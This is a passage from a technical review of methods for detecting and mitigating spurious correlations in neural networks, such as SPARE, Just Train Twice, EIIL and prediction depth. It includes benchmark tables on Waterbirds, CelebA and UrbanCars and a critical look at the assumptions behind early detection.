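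An error set can include most of the worst group and still match the minority poorly. The published figures for Waterbirds imply an error set of about 260 images: about 49 waterbirds on land, 70 landbirds on water, 140 waterbirds on water, and about four landbirds on land. More than half of the error set therefore comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water, and about half of the 240 minority images are missing from it.

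Liu and colleagues attribute the many images of waterbirds on water in the error set to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from rebalancing the classes. Swapping each image in the error set for a random one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged at 86%, which suggests that the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

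The error set also has to stay fixed. When the researchers updated it every 10 epochs while training the final model, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, but it was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50. This is probably because the model soon fits the examples with extra weight, which then drop out of the set and lose that weight.

The method needs no group labels for training images, but it needs some for validation images, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy there. Choosing by average accuracy instead reduced worst-group accuracy to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. A small labelled set can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. The larger obstacle is that someone has to know about the spurious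 feature to label even those images.

### Other signals

Learning from Failure, a method that Nam and colleagues published in 2020, compares the losses of two models that train side by side. The detection model is biased on purpose. If *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.95 keeps 96% of its usual influence, while one at p = 0.05 keeps only 12%. The model therefore concentrates on examples it already gets right, which strengthens its dependence on the background.

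Each example's weight in the training of the final model is

weight = detection loss / (detection loss + final loss)

Suppose the final model gives the correct label a probability of 50% on two photographs of ducks. If the detection model gives that label 5% for a duck in a forest and 95% for a duck on a lake, the photographs get weights of 0.81 and 0.07. An image that is equally hard for both models gets a weight of 0.5, so a blurred or mislabelled photograph counts for less than a clear minority example.

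EIIL, proposed by Creager and colleagues in 2021, looks for the split of the training data into two environments that most violates invariance. A model is *invariant* if the same version of it is best in every environment. One way to check this is to multiply all its logits by a common factor and see whether the best factor differs between environments. For a classifier that relies on the background, a larger factor lowers the loss where the background agrees with the label, because correct predictions become more confident, and a smaller factor lowers it where the background disagrees. EIIL searches for the two parts of the data whose losses change most strongly in opposite directions as the factor changes, then trains the final model with group DRO, using the parts as groups.

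With two classes, a larger factor lowers an example's loss exactly when the model classifies that example correctly. The search should therefore produce nearly the same split as a list of the model's errors. Yang and colleagues observed this on a subset of ImageNet, where one of EIIL's two groups contained only misclassified images. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that poorly inferred groups can also prevent the final model from learning the invariant feature.

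In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues proposed another signal: disagreement between an early-stopped model and the fully trained one. If the network learns the background first and the bird later, its answer should change on minority examples. On training images that the final network fits perfectly, disagreement is the same as an early error. On images kept out of training, however, disagreement can flag examples without using their labels.

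A network's internal representations may still separate the groups after its outputs no longer do. GEORGE, a method from 2020, clusters the representations of a fully trained network within each class. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le and colleagues, 2025) also uses clusters of representations, but instead of reweighting the data, it removes weights from the network until the remaining network groups images by class alone. On CelebA, removing 40% to 50% of the weights worked best, and the paper reports that average and worst-group accuracy both dropped once more than 70% were removed.

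### Clustering early outputs

SPARE, short for "separate early and resample", is the method that Yang and colleagues built on their theorem about early outputs. It has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the training examples by the network's outputs. The standard choice is k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.
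3. Choose *k* by the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are.
4. Give each example a sampling probability that depends on the size of its cluster, with examples in small clusters more likely to be drawn.
5. Train for the full number of epochs on batches drawn with these probabilities.

The silhouette score of an example compares *a*, its average distance to the other members of its cluster, with *b*, its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. It equals (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, the score is 0.9. A score near zero means the example lies between clusters.

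The sampling probability of example *i* is

p_i = (1/size_i)^r / Σ_j (1/size_j)^r

where size_i is the number of examples in its cluster. With r = 1, every cluster in a class supplies the same number of examples on average. Yang and colleagues used r = 1 for classes with an average silhouette score of at least 0.9, and 2 or 3 for the others.

On Waterbirds, the scores were 0.89 and 0.76, and *r* was 3 for both classes. If the clusters had matched the true groups, this setting would have made waterbirds on land about 356 times as likely to be drawn as waterbirds on water, reversing the correlation. The final model did well on every group, so the smaller clusters probably contained many majority images too. A high *r* can compensate for clusters that are only partly right.

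Clustering within each class avoids a weakness of error sets, which can split examples by label instead of by the spurious feature. On CelebA, the groups inferred by Just Train Twice and EIIL mostly followed hair colour (the label), while those from SPARE, which clusters within each class, mostly followed gender (the spurious feature).

SPARE still used group labels in these benchmarks. To choose the detection epoch, the researchers clustered the validation images at each candidate epoch, compared the clusters with the true groups, and picked the epoch that maximized the lowest recall across groups. This takes much less compute than training a final model for every candidate epoch, but it requires the same labels. On CelebA, they clustered the inputs to the last layer instead of the outputs because this improved worst-group accuracy the most, although the theorem covers only outputs.

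### Benchmark results

The next table shows the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues report. Compute is relative to ordinary training and excludes the search for good settings. CnC, a method from 2022, trains the final model to represent examples of the same class similarly, whether or not they contain the spurious feature.

| Method | Colored MNIST, five classes | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Cost |
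|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% | 1 |
| GEORGE | 76.4% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 35.2% | 2 |
| Learning from Failure | 0.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 34.0% | 2 |
| EIIL | 72.8% | 83.5% | 81.7% | 50.6% | 1 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% | 5–6 |
| CnC | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 2–12 |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% | 1 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% | 1 |

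SPARE had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, it took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for ordinary training and just over nine hours for Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice is slow because it repeats the error set so many times. On CelebA, it repeated about a tenth of the training images 50 times, which made the training set roughly six times as large. SPARE's clustering took less than a second on Waterbirds and about half a minute on CelebA.

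These scores measure the whole procedure, including how well the final stage uses the inferred groups. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping SPARE's groups for Waterbirds and changing only how they trained the final model. Worst-group accuracy was 86.2% with the repetition used in Just Train Twice, 87.6% with group DRO and 91.6% with SPARE's own sampling. About 3 points of SPARE's 8.5-point lead over Just Train Twice therefore came from the groups, and more than 5 came from the sampling. The 3 points are less certain, because the results with repetition varied by about that much between runs.

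Similarly, SPARE's lead over group DRO does not mean that inferred groups are better than true ones, because the two methods also train the final model differently. Even when the researchers sampled the true groups equally, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 86.3%.

There is less evidence on detection alone. Yang and colleagues found that Just Train Twice and EIIL placed many more minority examples in majority groups than SPARE did. They report overall minority recall only for the ImageNet subset, where it was 92.8% for SPARE, 85.4% for GEORGE, 82.6% for Just Train Twice and 78.8% for EIIL.

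### Two spurious features in one dataset

Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars in 2023 to test what happens when a dataset has more than one spurious feature. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to the right of the car. The label is the type of car, urban or country. The background is also urban or country, as is the object (a fireplug or stop sign for urban, a cow or horse for country). The background and the object each match the label in 95% of training images.

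A formula from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, by Fazla and Hashemi, helps to explain why this is difficult. At the start of training, the score for the correct label changes at a rate proportional to

β_core ± β_background(2α − 1) ± β_object(2α − 1)

Here α is the correlation strength and β is the strength of each feature, which plays the same role as squared magnitude in the two-feature model. The sign is plus if the feature agrees with the label and minus if it does not. Suppose the background has a strength of 3 and the car and the object each have a strength of 1. If the background and the object are independent within each class, the four kinds of image are:

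| Kind of image | Share of training set | Initial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both agree | 90.25% | 4.6 |
| Only the object disagrees | 4.75% | 2.8 |
| Only the background disagrees | 4.75% | −0.8 |
| Both disagree | 0.25% | −2.6 |

An early error set would contain only the images with an unusual background, and the object still agrees with the label in 95% of them. If the final stage gives these images half of the total weight, the background no longer predicts the label, but the object still does 95% of the time. The network is then more likely than before to rely on the object. Li and colleagues compare this to whac-a-mole.

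Early outputs contain more information than early errors in this example, because all four rates differ. A clustering method could in principle find the images with an unusual object even though the model classifies them correctly.

Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both disagreed with the label:

| Method | Detection epoch | Background disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
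|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| SPARE | 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

For both older methods, detecting in the second epoch instead of the first changed which feature the final model relied on more. SPARE kept both drops small.

However, SPARE's published scores on UrbanCars are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues say they calculated worst-group accuracy by subtracting the largest drop from the average accuracy. This matches the listed scores for Just Train Twice and EIIL, but for SPARE it gives 96.6% − 8.9% = 87.7%, not the listed 76.9%. Either figure is well above the 55.8% for the best rival that doesn't use group labels in training. The rivals' scores on UrbanCars and Colored MNIST come from earlier publications, so small differences on these datasets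 mean little.

### Separate scores for the bird and the background

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) argue that a single loss per example is a poor guide to which images a network needs. A photo of an ordinary duck in a forest can have a higher loss than one of a very unusual duck on a lake, because the background dominates the loss. Their method therefore scores the spurious and core features separately, then selects a small part of the training set.

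With one spurious feature, the formula above gives their condition for the background to dominate early training:

β_spurious × (2α − 1) > β_core

This is the same condition as in the two-feature model. Fazla and Hashemi prove that when it holds, the expected loss starts to fall below log 2 on majority examples and rise above it on minority examples. A loss of log 2, or about 0.69, corresponds to a random guess between two classes. The proof applies to very wide networks in which separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features.

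The method begins by training a biased model for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, every example gets the weight

exp(−loss / median loss)

An example's weight is 0.90 at a tenth of the median loss, 0.37 at the median, and less than 0.01 at five times the median. As in Learning from Failure, easy examples gain influence, so the model increasingly depends on the background.

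Next, Fazla and Hashemi freeze this model and train a new one, adding the logarithm of the biased model's probabilities to the new model's logits. If the biased model already gives the correct label a probability of 95% based on the background, the new model can reduce the loss only slightly. If the biased model gives it 5%, the new model has to add 2.94 to the logit for the correct label to make the two classes equally likely, which pushes it towards using the bird.

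Each image's two scores are its average losses over the training of the two models. The method is "memorisation-guided" because average loss substitutes for a memorisation score, which is the difference in a model's chance of classifying an example correctly with and without that example in the training set. Calculating the memorisation score directly would take more computation, because it requires retraining the model without each example.

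To select the images, the researchers cluster the loss curves from the biased model into a high-loss and a low-loss group. They keep the high-loss images, which should be the minority, and fill the remaining places from the low-loss group. For small selections, they usually draw these images evenly from 50 levels of core difficulty. They then train an ordinary network, with balanced classes, on the selected images. This method is close to subsampling, but with inferred groups. On Waterbirds, a selection of 10% contains about 480 images, so the 240 minority images would be half of it if the method found them all.

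The table shows worst-group accuracy with 10% of the training images. The last column shows how many points the method gained when the researchers replaced the inferred groups with the true ones. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and its spurious feature is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors.

| Dataset | Class-balanced training on all images | Selected 10% | Gain from true groups |
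|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 0.2 |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 56.6% | 83.4% | 4.9 |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 8.6 (with 20% selected) |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 0.9 |

The last column comes closer to measuring detection alone than the benchmark scores do. Inferring the groups barely lowered the score on Waterbirds. It lowered the score most on MetaShift, which has the weakest correlation of the four datasets, though the results there varied by more than four points between runs.

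Selecting more images weakened the effect, because most of the additional images came from the majority. With 80% of the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 83.7%. Selecting 10% of them also reduced average accuracy, from 98.0% to 92.8%.

A simpler selection method, keeping the 10% of images with the largest early prediction error, reached a surprisingly high 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It reached only 35.2% on MetaShift and 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, far below ordinary training. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a detection signal will work on other datasets.

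Fazla and Hashemi did not compare their method with SPARE, so these results do not show which is better. The two methods' scores on Waterbirds, 91.9% and 91.6%, are almost equal, but the class-balanced training baseline reached 81.2% in the newer experiments and only 62.8% in those of Yang and colleagues. The only spurious feature in UrbanCars-B is the background, so it does not test whether correcting one feature strengthens another. On Colored MNIST, Fazla and Hashemi tested their method on ten classes, but several of the scores they give for rival methods are identical to those that Yang and colleagues list for the five-class version.

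Fazla and Hashemi used no group labels for validation and took their training settings from earlier work instead of tuning them. However, their learning rate and weight penalty for Waterbirds match those Yang and colleagues chose by tuning, so group labels may have influenced the result indirectly.

### Removing examples

Researchers can remove the majority examples that contribute most to the spurious correlation instead of adding weight to minority examples. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that a small number of examples can cause most of a network's dependence on a spurious feature.

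They first trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used each image's early prediction error to estimate how hard its core feature was to learn. They then drew a line through the centre of each of 100 images from one class and trained a new network. To test whether it relied on the line, they added the same line to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. The network relied heavily on the line when the 100 training images were the hardest in their class, but the line had little or no effect when they were the easiest.

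Gradient starvation may explain this. The network soon classifies easy images correctly from the object itself. Hard images influence training for longer, so they do more to strengthen the network's reliance on the line.

Mulchandani and Kim therefore remove a small part of the training data that contains these hard examples. Their method does not require knowing which images contain the spurious feature, so it can be used when the feature is too rare or weak for group inference. They also report state-of-the-art results on benchmarks with strong correlations.

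With a strong correlation, though, early error no longer measures only the difficulty of the core feature, because minority examples have high errors too. When Fazla and Hashemi kept only the 80% of Waterbirds images with the lowest early error, worst-group accuracy fell to 28.6%. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found in *DROP* that existing methods for pruning training data to save compute can produce highly biased classifiers. Fazla and Hashemi avoid this problem by first setting aside the likely minority examples. When they select a large share of the data, they drop only low-loss images with difficult core features.

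Pruning also has to happen before the network learns the correlation. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers trained networks for 70 epochs, deleted every example with the spurious pattern, and continued training for another 70. The networks depended on the pattern about as much as before on all three datasets.

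## Recognising a spurious feature that nobody has named

Group inference sorts training examples, usually after someone already suspects a spurious correlation. Finding out whether a network is learning an unwanted feature, and which one, comes earlier and is harder. A method for doing this has to work without labels for attributes such as background or gender, and it should not flag a network that is learning only the core feature.

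### Prediction depth

Several methods look at a network's layers as well as its training epochs. They assume that early layers can compute only simple features, and that complex ones need more layers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses this assumption to define a measure for single examples, called *prediction depth*. At each layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar to the given image's, and predicts their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this prediction matches the network's final answer at every layer onward.

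For example, suppose the network labels a photograph "waterbird", and the nearest neighbours at layers 0 to 4 vote landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, waterbird. The prediction depth is 3, because layer 2 is the last layer where the vote differs from the network's label. If a bright blue lake made every vote "waterbird", even the one based on raw pixels, the depth would be 0.

The comparison is with the network's answer, not the true label, so a duck in a forest can also have a low depth if the early layers already classify it as "landbird".

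Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on each of several image datasets and found that, on average, the networks learned images with a low prediction depth earlier in training. Predictions with a low depth were also more likely to be correct on new images from the same source. A low depth is therefore usually a good sign, and is suspicious only if the task should have been hard.

### Suspiciously easy images

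In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used prediction depth to look for spurious features during training. They call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the task harder for the network, and benign otherwise. They hypothesise that harmful features are the easy ones that the first layers learn early in training, so monitoring those layers should reveal them.

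They first tested whether only easy spurious features do harm. Their images, like those in MNIST-CIFAR, had two halves that each predicted the label perfectly. They compared the difficulty of the halves using the mean prediction depth of each half's source dataset. These datasets included Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the spurious half of the test images.

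| Spurious half (mean depth) | Core half (mean depth) | Accuracy from the core half alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.8% |

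The network ignored the spurious half when that half was harder than the core half, and relied on it when it was much easier. In the last row, the depths differ by only about one layer. Accuracy there varied by about 20 percentage points between runs because different starting weights led the network to different features.

Murali and colleagues look for a spurious feature in a whole dataset by plotting how many images have each prediction depth. When they added a white patch to the images in Kuzushiji-MNIST, in a different place for each of the ten classes, the mean depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with the patch got about 8% of the original characters right, compared with about 98% for a network trained without it.

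The researchers then studied chest X-rays. In one dataset, most of the pneumonia images came from one collection and most of the healthy images from another. In a second dataset, the Covid-19 images and the healthy images also came from different sources. Both depth plots had a tall peak in the first four layers, although these diagnoses are hard even for people. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, to see what the network was using. At layer 4, it highlighted areas outside the lungs.

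The most realistic test used X-rays from a single source, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A drain is a spurious feature because it shows that someone has already made the diagnosis. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for diseased patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. The depth plot had peaks at layers 4 and 40, where Grad-CAM highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The mean depth was 53 when every diseased patient in the data had a drain and 75 when none did.

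A similar pattern appeared in ordinary photographs. A network trained mostly on cows on grass and birds on water reached 97.2% accuracy in training but 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped. Its depth plot had a peak at the first layer. Training on balanced backgrounds moved the plot towards later layers and raised test accuracy to 80.2%.

### When the peak appears

In the NIH data, the peaks at layers 4 and 40 were visible after one epoch and stayed about the same size for the rest of training. In the other datasets with spurious features, the early peak was visible by the second epoch. The accuracy and AUC curves showed no comparable warning sign.

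Early in training, a network's predictions for many images are still unsettled. Murali and colleagues treat an image's depth as undefined if its nearest neighbours are split almost evenly at any of the last three layers. In the NIH data, these images gradually joined a peak at layer 88 as training continued. The plot after one epoch therefore omits them, but it already includes the easy images.

Murali and colleagues explain the shift in depth through *usable information*, a measure from earlier work. It records how much a particular type of model reduces its uncertainty about the label by seeing the input. Ordinary mutual information would stay the same if someone encrypted every image without losing any data, even though a network could no longer learn much from the images. For one example, the usable information in bits is

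log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y)

where g′(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label *y* after seeing the image *x*, and g(y) is the probability it gives without the image. With two equally common classes, a model that gives the correct label 90% has gained 0.85 bits.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, a dataset with lower prediction depths contains more usable information. Their measurements agree with this, since the uncertainty left after seeing the image was 0.117 when every diseased patient had a drain and 0.232 when none did. But a small difference in mean depth is not enough, because the proof's bounds can rank two datasets only if the layers between their typical depths add more information than the remaining layers could. The result also applies to any easy feature, so it cannot show that a feature is spurious.

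Interpreting the plots also requires someone to judge how hard the task should be. MNIST, for example, has a low mean depth because its digits are easy to read, so an early peak there would be no cause for concern. Murali and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious peak and do not report how often the method misses a spurious feature or raises a false alarm. When a tube is highlighted, someone also has to recognise that it is a treatment and not a symptom.

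The early layers of the full network seem to matter. When the researchers instead measured difficulty with an ensemble of very small convolutional networks, they could still find simple artefacts in the NIH images but not the drains. A network this small reached an AUC of only 0.58 even when they trained it specifically to detect drains. A spurious feature can therefore be easy for a deep network to learn but too complex for a very small network to detect.

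### Confident errors in early layers

An *early readout* is a prediction made by a small classifier attached to an early layer. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA for one epoch and then fitted a linear classifier to each layer. On Waterbirds, the early layers misclassified nearly all the minority examples, while the final layer got many more of them right. The results on CelebA were similar.

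Only about 10% to 20% of the misclassified images came from the worst groups, so the researchers also measured the *confidence margin*, the difference between the two highest class probabilities. Errors on minority examples had larger margins than other errors, especially in early layers. This makes sense if the early layers depend on the background, because a forest behind a duck is stronger evidence for the wrong class than a blurred photograph is for any class.

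Tiwari and colleagues used this signal in *distillation*, where a small student network learns to match the outputs of a larger teacher. If the early readout is right about an image, the image keeps a weight of 1. If it is wrong, the weight is

exp(β × margin^α)

where α and β are settings. With β = 4 and α = 1, an error made with 95% confidence in a two-class task has a margin of 0.9 and gets a weight of about 37. At 55% confidence, the weight is only 1.5. The researchers updated the readout after every epoch, so the weights changed as the student learned.

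The table gives worst-group accuracy. Plain distillation here means that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, with equal weights.

| Dataset | Student without a teacher | Plain distillation | With early readouts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8% | 84.9% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 44.1% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.5% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
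| MultiNLI | 14.1% | 51.0% | 78.9% | 77.7% |

The teacher accounted for most of the improvement on all four datasets, though the early readouts added a further 28 points on MultiNLI. The teacher was trained on group labels with group DRO, and the researchers chose the settings using group labels in the validation data. The method therefore did not have to discover an unknown feature without group labels.

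Tiwari and Shenoy's Google blog post about this work, *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (2024), calls confidence on these errors "a fairly strong, automated indicator" of dependence on potentially spurious features. The experiments support the narrower claim that confident errors help to pick out minority examples within a dataset that has a known spurious feature. All four datasets had one, so the experiments do not show how often a dataset without a spurious feature would produce the same signal. Mislabelled images, for example, could also cause confident errors.

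### Erasing what the early layers find

Training can also steer a network away from an easy feature that nobody has identified. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) train the main network as usual while a small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from one of the main network's intermediate layers. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and change the layers below it until its predictions are as close as possible to equal probabilities for every class. This removes the information the auxiliary network was using, so the main network's later layers have to use other features.

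They tested the method on digits whose colour matched the label perfectly in training. When they randomised the colours in the test images, the network with the sieve classified 99.5% correctly, compared with 57.0% after ordinary training. On MNIST-CIFAR, where the simple feature is a digit and the complex feature is a photograph, the sieve raised accuracy on images with randomised digits only from 58.1% to 62.4%. In both cases, they chose the settings using validation images in which the simple feature was randomised, which required knowing which feature the network should ignore.

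The next table includes two datasets not yet described. BAR contains photographs of six human activities. Each activity has a typical background in the training set, such as rock for climbing, and a different background in the test set. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary networks trained on ImageNet misclassify.

| Test | Ordinary training | Best rival | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
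| BAR, settings chosen on training-like images | 35.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| BAR, settings chosen on test-like images | 51.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| CelebA, only images that break the correlation | 52.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

BAR is the most interesting case because its training set contains no examples that break the correlation, so there would be none for group inference to find. The first row comes closest to a realistic search for an unknown feature, since the researchers had no unusual backgrounds to guide their choice of settings. But the sieve's lead over the best rival there is small, about the same as the variation between its runs. On CelebA, the researchers chose settings by their average accuracy over groups, which requires gender labels in the validation data.

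The sieve removes easy features, whether or not they are spurious. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may be the best predictor in some datasets, and they rely on validation accuracy to decide how much to erase. If the validation images contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, validation accuracy may be higher when the network keeps the spurious feature. Someone also has to inspect the network afterwards to find out what the sieve has erased.

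### Green leaves and insects

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest example of finding an unnamed spurious feature through early training. They applied SPARE, their method of clustering a network's early outputs, to Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs, frogs and insects. Nobody had listed spurious features for this dataset. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and looked at the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8.

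The researchers started with the clusters in which the network most often confused one class with another, and noticed that it labelled many frogs as insects. By epoch 8, the insect class had split into two visibly different clusters, one full of insects on green leaves. They confirmed with Grad-CAM that the network was using the leaf, and it still used it at the end of training.

All nine classes, not only the insects, had split into an easy and a hard cluster. In each class, the network correctly classified at least 99% of the training images in the easy cluster but at most 64% of those in the hard one. The split alone could not have shown that the green leaf was a problem, so people had to look at the images and know that a leaf is not part of an insect.

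Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand, in both the training and test sets. The 92.8% minority recall mentioned earlier is SPARE's score against these labels. But the researchers chose what to label after looking at SPARE's clusters, so the score measures how well the clusters match the feature those clusters revealed. It does not account for any spurious features the clusters missed.

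Retraining with SPARE raised accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%, and on the insect minority from 91.7% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 96.0% to 95.4%. The frog result is less certain than it looks because the improvement may come from only three images. Both percentages fit a test group of 26, with 21 classified correctly before retraining and 24 after. Just Train Twice also reached 92.3% on the frog minority, but its accuracy on the insect minority dropped to 75.0%.

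The researchers chose when to cluster without group labels, but they compared the candidate epochs by the final model's average accuracy on the test set. They report that SPARE was not sensitive to the choice of epoch. The useful clusters took longer to form than the two epochs needed on Waterbirds, probably because this network was not pretrained.

Researchers still use early layers to look for unlabelled features. *Debiasify* (2025), for example, clusters the representations in a network's shallow layers, partly to handle classes that contain several spurious features. But no test published in 2025 or 2026, on language models or medical images, appears to measure how reliably anyone can detect an unnamed spurious feature in the first epochs of training.

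## Testing the argument for early detection

Murali and colleagues rest their search for spurious features in early layers on three premises: spurious features do harm only when they are easier to learn than the core feature, a network's first layers learn the easy features, and networks learn easy features before hard ones. Group inference needs more than this, because it has to pick out particular training examples as well as a feature. Written out in full, the argument for early detection has six premises:

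1. The spurious feature is simpler than the core feature for the network in question.
2. The network learns the spurious feature in a separate, earlier phase.
3. Some training examples break the correlation.
4. Early errors mark those examples, and not mislabelled, rare or difficult ones.
5. Researchers can choose the moment to look without group labels.
6. A feature that the network learns early is one that its users do not want it to rely on.

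### Simpler for which network?

A feature that one network learns easily can be useless to another. Murali and colleagues give the example of classifying digits as even or odd when every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A fully connected network learns the position of the patch and fails when the patch moves. A Deep Sets network cuts the image into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results without regard to position, so it cannot use the patch to predict the label.

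Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, looked for such differences in ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 and measured how well it separated each pair of classes. It was almost perfect at telling flowers from aquatic mammals but much worse at telling insects from other invertebrates. The order of difficulty differed in other models, though the rankings were always partly similar. The distance between the average images of two classes explained almost none of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.058). Which feature will be simple for a given network is therefore hard to predict from the data alone.

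Methods that use a small or specially designed detection model may miss a feature that the final model learns easily, as very small networks missed chest drains. The choice of optimiser can also change which feature a network learns first.

The argument assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than core features. When a spurious feature is clearly harder, this assumption fails, but little is lost. In Murali and colleagues' experiments with joined images, networks ignored a spurious half that was harder than the core half, so a method that missed it would have missed nothing important. However, a spurious feature can also slow the learning of a core feature that is only slightly more complex.

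Acting on a false signal can also do damage. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a variant of the five-class Colored MNIST in which the colour appears as a patch and they could control how hard it was to learn. When the coloured pixels could appear almost anywhere in the image, ordinary training reached 86.4% worst-group accuracy because the network made little use of colour. Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on early errors, averaged 32.5%, and its results varied widely between runs. The network never learned the majority examples reliably, so its errors gave little information about colour.

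### When the two features arrive together

Even when the spurious feature is simpler, a network may start learning the core feature while it is still learning the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues tested group inference on two datasets designed to make these phases overlap. One had a spurious staircase function of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14, a correlation strength of 90% and 60,000 examples. The other was the harder version of MNIST-CIFAR, with cats and dogs in the core half and trucks and automobiles in the spurious half.

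They paused training after every epoch, inferred the minority with Just Train Twice and with SPARE (which clusters early outputs), and compared the result with the true minority. If A is the set of examples that a method flags and B is the true minority, the *Jaccard score* is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Suppose the true minority has 240 images and a method flags 240, of which 120 are correct. The two sets then cover 360 images between them, and the score is 0.33.

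On the parity data, where the spurious feature has a clear early phase, both methods found the minority. On the two harder datasets, scores stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. For a flagged set the same size as the true minority, this means that fewer than two thirds of the flagged examples belonged to the minority.

A method can work despite a low Jaccard score. The error set that Just Train Twice collected on Waterbirds has a score of only about 0.3, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points, partly because the error set also rebalanced the classes. The classes in Qiu's datasets were already balanced, so there was no such benefit. Upsampling the best inferred groups from any epoch gave a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the staircases and 53% on the joined images, where guessing would give 50%.

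The debiasing methods also lowered the networks' overall accuracy. On data with all groups equally common, accuracy fell from 78% with ordinary training to between 35% and 64% with debiasing on the staircases, and from 69% to between 39% and 58% on the joined images. Qiu and colleagues had already picked the epoch with the best groups, so better timing would not have helped.

The researchers also report poor scores on all the real datasets they tested, which weakens the objection that they built the other two to cause trouble. In text, the two features may not be separate, because removing a negative word from a sentence can change its meaning and therefore the correct label.

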